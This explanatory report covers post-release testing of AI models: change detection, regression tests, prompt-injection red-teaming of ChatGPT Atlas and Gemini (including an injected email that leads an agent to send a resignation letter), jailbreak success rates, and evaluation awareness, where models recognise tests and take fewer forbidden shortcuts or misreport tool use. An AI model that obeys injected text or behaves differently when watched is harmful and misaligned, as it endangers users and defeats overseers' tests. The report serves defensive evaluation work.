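A much cheaper test can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. For each reply, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they looked for large shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a repeated algebra test.

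Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned the probabilities of the model's words. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore present a method that needs only the words themselves. They search for inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, because even a tiny change in the model can then make one of those words stop appearing. Over 23 days, they detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

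The shop could run such a check every hour and start its 590 tests when the result changes. The tests would then run sooner after an unannounced model replacement, but the check would probably miss a rare routing fault. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the 24 hourly checks would include a misrouted request on only about 18% of days. If the check queried the model directly, it would also miss a bug in the agent's own software.

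### Pinned versions and regression tests

Many providers let customers pin a model version, which means requesting a fixed, dated version instead of the newest one. Customers can then test a new version before switching to it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found no changes in 19 services on OpenAI's own API over a combined 6.9 years of observation, so pinning can work well. But 34 of the 37 suspected changes they found affected models with openly published weights (the numbers a model learns in training), where customers might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two refused to give details and two did not reply.

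A service can change even if the model's weights stay the same. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, noted that Anthropic had said it does not change a released model's weights without changing its version number. Yet a faulty update to the software that runs the models degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Faults can also vary by platform. Misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% overall, but at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% on Google's. A company that tested the model through Google would almost certainly have missed the problems customers had elsewhere.

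A pinned version also keeps its old weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, on 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, so a customer who stayed with the March version would have remained more vulnerable to this jailbreak. Providers eventually retire old versions, which forces customers to move to newer ones.

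Regression tests help the shop move to a new model version. The shop repeats a fixed set of tasks after every change and compares the results with earlier ones. It might save several hundred emails with the correct decision for each. Sending the same emails to both versions can reduce the number needed to detect a rise in the error rate. In the best case, where the new version repeats all the old mistakes and adds new ones, about 260 emails are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 5%.

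Comparing individual answers can also reveal changes that overall accuracy doesn't show. On a US medical examination, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. If the refund agent now handles late returns correctly but sends some payments to the wrong card, the total number of mistakes may stay the same while the losses grow.

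Fixed tests cover only the problems that someone thought to include. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so repeating its existing tests more often would not have tested for it. A shop that sends each test email in a new session would also miss a bug like the one in Claude Code, which appeared only after an hour's pause. When a customer reports a new kind of mistake, the shop can add a test for it, but it also has to run that test on the old version before the provider retires that version.

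## ChatGPT Atlas: an automated attacker run against a product in use

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it tries to find problems before users do in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it had launched in October. In agent mode, Atlas reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, and it can do this while logged in to the user's email and other accounts. A hostile instruction on a web page or in an email could therefore lead it to forward private documents or send money.

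### How the cycle works

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model whose job is to attack the browser agent. OpenAI trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and the training strengthens those that lead to success. The cycle has five steps:

1. The attacker writes a hostile text, such as an email, and sends it to a simulator.
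2. The simulator works out how the browser agent would behave if it came across the text. It returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text in the light of this record and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to resist the attacks, giving priority to those that still work. It also uses the records to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and safety instructions.
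5. OpenAI releases the new version to users, and the attacker starts on that one.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a harmful task can take many steps, and the attacker often learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. Most earlier automated attackers had produced simple failures, such as a single wrong tool call, but OpenAI's could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

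In OpenAI's example, the attacker places an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the email, mistakes its text for an instruction and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

In the same post, OpenAI tells users that agents are designed to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as sending an email. It doesn't say whether this safeguard was on in the example, so readers can't tell whether a real user would have had a chance to stop the letter. It also doesn't say how closely the simulated agent matches the one customers use.

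### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI described the design of the cycle, gave one example and announced that a retrained agent had reached all Atlas users. It did not publish the attack success rate before or after the update, how many attacks the attacker had tried, how many had worked, what the search had cost or how long each fix had taken. It also did not report whether the retrained agent had become worse at ordinary tasks.

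Outsiders can conclude that the cycle found at least one serious kind of attack and that OpenAI responded to it. They can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI could have published the same post whether the update had lowered the attacker's success rate from 30% to 28% or from 30% to 1%.

A company can publish such rates without giving away its attacks. Anthropic did so for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. It compared the original configuration with a later one, using an internal attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. A chart shows the attacker's success rate against four models, each tested alone, with the old safeguards, and with the improved ones.

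The figures OpenAI published with its models in 2026 do little to fill the gap. According to VentureBeat, the document released with GPT-5.5 in April covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services. The Atlas attacker was meant to go beyond known attacks. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks in the chat rarely worked, but that attacks through tools and outside content, which a browser agent encounters on every page it opens, succeeded more often.

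Some security experts doubted from the start that the cycle would solve the underlying problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Fortune that automated attacks can catch obvious failures, but he wanted much clearer limits on what such agents may do and whose instructions they follow (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had given a similar warning that month, advising organisations to limit the damage an attack can do because they may never be able to prevent every attack. OpenAI largely agrees. It expects to work on prompt injection for years and advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

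### Google's tests of Gemini

Google had published a much more detailed account of a similar programme in May 2025. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. In each test, the conversation already contains a secret, such as the user's passport number, when the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation containing hostile text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses a tool to send the correct secret to the attacker.

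The automated attackers developed their attacks on one set of invented conversations, and the researchers measured success on 500 others with different secrets. A single hostile text had to work across all of them, as it would for a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of people. In every scenario, at least one of three attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of conversations. Producing a highly effective attack cost less than $10.

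Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks, each paired with a safe response. When the researchers repeated 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They then let the three attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5, with these results:

| Scenario | Attacker | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
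|---|---|---:|---:|
| Email | A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | C | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, but attacker A remained almost as successful as before in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that without these further tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. Some of the difference between the 18% and the 94.6% may be due to the scenario, because the old attacks covered five tools and three kinds of secret, while the 94.6% comes from one scenario.

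The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Attacker A's success rate fell by 46 points in the email scenario but by only 5 in the calendar scenario. The success rates of attackers B and C fell more in the calendar scenario, so training can carry over to a new tool. But a company that retrains its agent on the attacks it has found can't assume the protection will extend to tools it adds later.

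Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut attacker A's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. Such a warning may be hard to use in a real product, since people sometimes want an assistant to share their details with someone they trust.

Google also found a reason to keep old attacks when it tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against each of the three attackers. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the undefended model worked better than attacks developed against the defence itself. The researchers suspect that some defences give an automated attacker misleading feedback without making the model safe.

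Unlike OpenAI, Google published success rates and the number of queries each attack needed. But it tested the model without the additional safeguards in its public products, so its figures don't measure the risk to customers.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Before Gemini 2.5, another model had also looked much safer in a fixed test than against new attacks. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and new attacks raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. The team had developed these attacks on a random selection of tasks in a simulated office and measured them on other tasks there. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments not used in their development. The older attacks had still shown a real improvement, because they worked much less often on this version of the model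 than on the previous one. But a buyer who saw only those results would not have known how vulnerable the agent remained to new attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can make mistakes.

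Some defences added instructions to the prompt, others trained the model on known attacks, and others used a separate filter to detect hostile text. Of four filters, three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

| System tested | Fixed or earlier attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
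| Agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5, different scenarios (Shi and colleagues) | 18% | up to 94.6% |
| Two defences that change the prompt (Nasr and colleagues) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Model trained to resist injections (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |

The high figures are for very determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power, and for each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how hard that would be. A fraudster who writes to the refund shop once, without knowing its filter, would succeed much less often.

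Public competitions better show what many people with different skills can achieve. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Per user session, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

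The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be a demanding test before it becomes outdated.

In the follow-up competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the first competition because the scenarios were new, and in most of them an attack now also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's reply. Changing the scenarios keeps a recurring competition difficult but makes it harder to see whether agents are becoming safer.

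The follow-up competition also offers some evidence about how long testing should continue. Across more than 270,000 attempts in total, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end. If participants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit, successes would have become rarer, and there was no sign of this. Part of the steady growth may, however, come from people reusing a method that worked, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates.

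### Results from 2026

The success rates of 80% or more in the 2025 studies are poor estimates for the best models of 2026. According to Anthropic results reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against a browser agent without safeguards succeeded 50.7% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026), and 5.9% for Mythos Preview (which was not on general sale). With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%.

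Opus 5, which had no successful attacks against it in 129 browser scenarios, followed in July. It also did best in Gray Swan's more general test. According to The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The 63-fold difference between Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards matters to the refund shop, which may not get Anthropic's browser safeguards if it rents the model and builds its own agent.

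### Does a working attack always exist?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

Vassilev treats a guardrail as a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The argument concerns the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.

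Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one such prompt. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found that prompt, and print it. The search program contains a fixed set of instructions and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits. It would therefore print a prompt that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

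Vassilev's proof doesn't establish the conclusion that some hostile prompts will get past any guardrail. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, and a filter doesn't need to verify it to recognise a request for bomb-making instructions. A filter that blocks every prompt would also stop every attack, though it would make the agent unusable. The conclusion is more plausible for guardrails that have to let ordinary language through.

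A tester cannot in practice try every possible prompt. The number is finite because models limit prompt length, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, and most models accept far longer texts.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it means only that some failing input exists, and the shop needs to know how often its agent will fail. The conclusion holds equally for an agent that fails on one hostile email in a billion and an agent that fails on every second one. The argument would refute a certificate that promised complete protection, but not one stating that a particular team, with a particular budget, had succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

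The proof also gives attackers no method for finding the failing input. In its June 2026 statement on Vassilev's work, NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. For the refund shop, an attack that costs €10 to develop pays for itself with the first €100 refund. If it cost €10,000, the fraudster would need a hundred refunds to break even, and the shop would have more time to notice. The cost of the first successful attack is therefore worth measuring alongside the success rate.

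### What a company's own attacker can miss

One objection to the Atlas cycle is that a company's attacker finds only what the company built it to look for. Someone at OpenAI has to decide which outcomes count as a successful attack, and the post mentions sending emails and making bank transactions. If the training doesn't reward the attacker for making the agent leave an urgent message out of a summary, the attacker is unlikely to learn how to do it.

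Retraining makes OpenAI's own measurements harder to interpret. Once OpenAI has trained the agent to resist its attacker, a low success rate for that attacker shows only that the training worked against it, and other attackers may still succeed. In Google's calendar scenario, for example, attacker C's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while attacker A still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

Human attackers can find weaknesses that programs miss. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants together succeeded in every case. The human result combines the efforts of more than 500 competition participants, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which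 OpenAI hides from outsiders. A company that uses only human or only automated attackers will probably miss attacks that the other kind would find.

OpenAI also plans to add real attackers' techniques to the cycle. This would widen the search, but only to techniques that attackers have already tried and OpenAI has noticed.

Competitions bring in attackers whom the company has not trained or hired, although the AI companies helped design the scenarios in Gray Swan's follow-up competition. The result also depends on who takes part, because a small number of skilled people found a large share of the successful attacks. Afterwards, Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received the full data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* states that the agency will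 use the data to improve its own security tests, so a government test of one company's model can include attacks that another company's testers never thought of.

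## Diesel cars and AI models that behave differently under test

All the tests described so far rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that behaved differently during testing. The case is useful as a regulatory experiment because its outcome is known. The approval test missed the problem, an outside measurement found it, and regulators then changed the test.

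### Three cars on the road

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. To get approval in the United States, a car had to keep these emissions below a limit in a laboratory test, where it ran on rollers and followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, turned to engineers at West Virginia University to find out how much European diesel cars emitted on American roads. In a talk about the project, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) date the first contact to November 2012. The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000.

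*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports on three cars that carried portable instruments on five Californian routes covering motorways, cities and hills. All three were certified to the same emissions limit, about 0.043 grams per kilometre, and none showed a fault code. Two of them also took the standard test in the laboratory of California's regulator, the Air Resources Board.

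| Car | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km (passed) | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km (passed) | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | not tested | at or below the limit, except about 10 times in the hills |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. A cold engine could not explain the gap, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km. But it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so it could also have passed a road test on an easy route.

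### From a discrepancy to an admission

Thompson and colleagues identified the three cars only by letter and limited their conclusions to those cars. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later named the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

When regulators asked about the results, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update, but the Air Resources Board tested them again in 2015 and still found high emissions. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Volkswagen admitted only then that its software detected the laboratory test.

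According to a notice the US Environmental Protection Agency published in September 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect emissions tests. When these matched a test, the car ran its emission controls fully, and otherwise it reduced them. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

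In its own account, West Virginia University (2019) credits the ICCT with starting the work and the Air Resources Board with continuing it, and says luck played a major role. A cheap outside measurement was enough to find the discrepancy, but getting an admission took another 16 months because high emissions on the road can have innocent causes. The regulators got the admission by withholding the next certificate, which the university had no power to do.

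### What Europe changed

European diesels also emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, which on average emitted about seven times the EU's new limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. A European working group was already preparing road tests before Volkswagen's admission, though the scandal added pressure to finish the reform.

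Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a road test with portable instruments to get EU approval, and since September 2019 the requirement has covered all new cars. The tester can vary the route and the traffic within set bounds, so software can't recognize the test from one known pattern of speeds. The road limit for nitrogen oxides was at first 168 mg/km, about twice the laboratory limit, and later 114 mg/km. Part of the margin above the laboratory limit covers the measurement error of portable instruments.

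The EU also extended road testing to cars already in use. Approval authorities must check a share of the models they approved, and accredited independent laboratories can also run these checks. Since September 2020, a regulation has required every member state to test a minimum number of vehicles on its market each year. The European Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

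Diesel cars approved under these rules have generally stayed within the road limit in later tests. Their emissions were roughly 80% or more below the 2014 average of about 560 mg/km. This percentage is only a rough guide because the 2014 sample was small and some of its cars were already fairly clean.

The road test still misses some emissions. The rules limit the temperatures and altitudes it covers, and a car may emit more outside those limits, in a hard frost or on a high mountain pass. Older diesels stayed on the road with their old certificates. Rare events are also easy to miss. Car B in the American study burned its soot filter clean about every 756 km, and during cleaning the number of particles in the exhaust rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If a road test covers 80 km, a cleaning will begin during only about one test in nine.

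### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can also tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what a model represents internally from what it writes and does. The six models studied were all open-weight, and all of them distinguished tests from real use internally. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting tests.

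In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can distinguish tests from real use. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 collections. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

Newer models can be good at telling tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of the records in each of six groups of conventional tests, but for only 5.4% of real conversations. The cues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the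 real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of cases, but it never did so in the coding and mathematics tests.

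Checking a model's written reasoning can also miss most of its awareness that it may be in a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in a model's internal activity and published the results in its April 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a release. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports unstated awareness in about 29% of transcripts. Among individual turns with clear signs of awareness, about six in seven showed them only in the internal activity.

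Later system cards from 2026 give similar or higher rates, though their methods differ. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted a transcript only if the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results.

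In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice placed models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The added line also told the models about the test, and they may behave differently when they notice a test by themselves.

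### Why recognition weakens a release test

Suppose the refund agent makes a forbidden payment in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. Suppose it correctly identifies 99% of tests, as GPT-5.2 did, and mistakes 5.4% of real emails for tests. In an examination with 300 emails, it would classify only about three as real. It would have a 74% chance of passing without a violation, in which case the examiner would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1%. In real use, it would make a forbidden payment in about 9.5% of cases.

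These behaviour rates are invented, and no study cited here found an agent whose behaviour changes so sharply under test. The example does show why a larger test is a poor remedy. If tested on 3,000 emails, the agent would probably fail, but the measured rate would be about 0.1%, still far below the true rate. In Singh's theorem, an outside attacker makes a certified agent worse, whereas this agent would get worse without one.

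A test can also overstate how badly a model behaves in deployment, because the model may act more recklessly when it believes that nothing around it is real, as in the 2026 incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Developers acknowledge that models may behave differently under test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 warns that flaws in the simulated computers used for testing can reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tells readers to interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

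### Tests built from real usage

If models can recognise artificial tests, testers can start from real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues take a conversation that a user had with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same graders count the same misbehaviour in real traffic, so anyone with access to that traffic can check how well the test predicted it.

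GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. If the examination in the example above used 300 such emails, the agent would make about 28 forbidden payments and almost certainly fail.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older set of deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 10 cases in 100,000, the actual number would typically be between about 7 and 15.

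The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering could reduce. Overall, the method was no more accurate than simply forecasting that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most, which are the ones that matter for a release decision.

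Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have real effects. If the refund shop replayed last month's emails with a new model and the real payment system, it would pay last month's refunds again. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, and a model that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool replies.

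Replaying old traffic doesn't produce new attacks and is a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Who can use the records

Privacy limits both what a company can replay and who can check the result. OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve models, and it removed identifying information automatically. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and all API traffic, so a shop that rents a model through the API is outside the main sample. The shop could replay its own customers' emails, but it would first have to remove names, addresses and card numbers without making the emails look artificial.

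The engineers in West Virginia needed only three cars and a set of instruments to check a manufacturer's figures, but the most realistic material for testing an AI model belongs to the company whose model is being examined. Outside examiners therefore have less to work with. When Williams and colleagues repeated their method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

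### Where the comparison fails

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to pass a test that the cars would otherwise have failed. Investigators could look for the code, courts could ask who had ordered it, and the company could remove it.

A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Developers train models on huge numbers of graded tasks, and a model can learn what such tasks look like. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 reasoned about an unmentioned grader in most of its long programming tasks at the start of one stage of training. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, whereas Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently under test.

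Recognising a test is therefore not, by itself, evidence of deceit, and a model that recognises every test may still behave the same way in all of them. The refund shop, however, bears the same loss whether its agent's good test results came from a programmer's trick or from a side effect of training. In both cases, the examiner has to compare behaviour under test with behaviour in use. For cars, that means measuring the same gas in the same units, but for an agent, someone first has to decide what counts as misbehaviour and build a grader to detect it. Some of OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

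## Attacks on live systems: European banks and the AI test incidents of 2026

Examiners can learn how a system behaves in use by attacking it while people are using it. The Netherlands has tested critical financial infrastructure this way since 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). The European Central Bank (ECB) introduced a common European version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since 17 January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the digital security of financial companies, has required the most important of these companies to undergo such tests.

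DORA calls the method threat-led penetration testing. An ordinary penetration test usually looks for technical weaknesses in a single system. A threat-led test starts with the attackers that a particular bank is likely to face, and the testers may try to deceive its staff as well as attack its software. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to carry out these tests on the live systems that customers depend on.

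### Who takes the test, and what happens

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details. The duty applies to systemically important banks, the largest trading venues and insurers, and the central institutions that settle trades and hold securities. It also covers payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years. The responsible authority can exempt a listed company whose risks don't justify a test, and it can add others. The refund shop is far too small to be covered, although its bank may well be on the list.

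According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), each company must take the test at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval. After the authority's notice, a bank has three months to submit a project plan and six to submit the scope, which lists the critical functions to attack. An outside firm then typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. The bank chooses at least three of the scenarios the firm proposes, and at most one may rest on an imagined future threat.

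The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers try to reach agreed targets inside the bank's live systems and report on their progress every week. If they get stuck, the bank can give them information or access, so that everything behind a strong barrier still gets tested. The refund shop could do the same by letting some hostile emails past its mail filter, to see what the agent does when the filter fails.

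After the attack, the testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks, they go through each step again with the bank's defenders, who write their own report. Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan that gives the root cause of each weakness. If every step took the longest time mentioned here and the attack lasted exactly 12 weeks, the process would take about 14 months, even if approvals were instant.

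At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation that the bank conducted it according to the rules. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure. The *TIBER Short Read*, from the Dutch and German central banks (DNB and Bundesbank), explains that nobody can pass or fail the test. A bank can receive its attestation even if every attack succeeded, which removes one reason to arrange an easy test.

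### Secrecy and the power to stop

Inside the bank, only a small control team and the relevant board members know about the test. The defenders learn of it afterwards. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem. The participants use a code name for the test, and the ECB may refuse the attestation if the secret gets out.

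The control team also has to keep the test from doing damage. An attack on live systems can crash them, destroy data or expose it. The head of the control team can suspend the test when such a danger arises. Under the ECB's guide, the team can also order a pause at any time if the authority's test manager agrees. If the testers find a weakness that puts the bank in imminent danger, the bank hears about it immediately, without waiting for the final report.

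The European Commission also limits what testers may do. They must not deliberately interrupt a critical service, change data in an uncontrolled way or attack systems outside the agreed scope. They need insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. When they finish, they have to remove the tools they installed and securely delete any passwords they obtained.

### Findings, costs and the gap between tests

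The authorities don't publish each bank's results, though banks can share their findings anonymously within a trusted group. Britain has a similar but separate scheme, CBEST, and publishes a yearly summary. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which testers exploited basic weaknesses such as missing software updates and poor passwords. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling.

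The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. This shows that even large, closely supervised institutions have many weaknesses left for a skilled attacker to find, though the attack success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts. In the same cycle, the companies rated their own work on threat intelligence above their targets in every area. These ratings are much more favourable than the test results, but they cover only part of the companies' defences.

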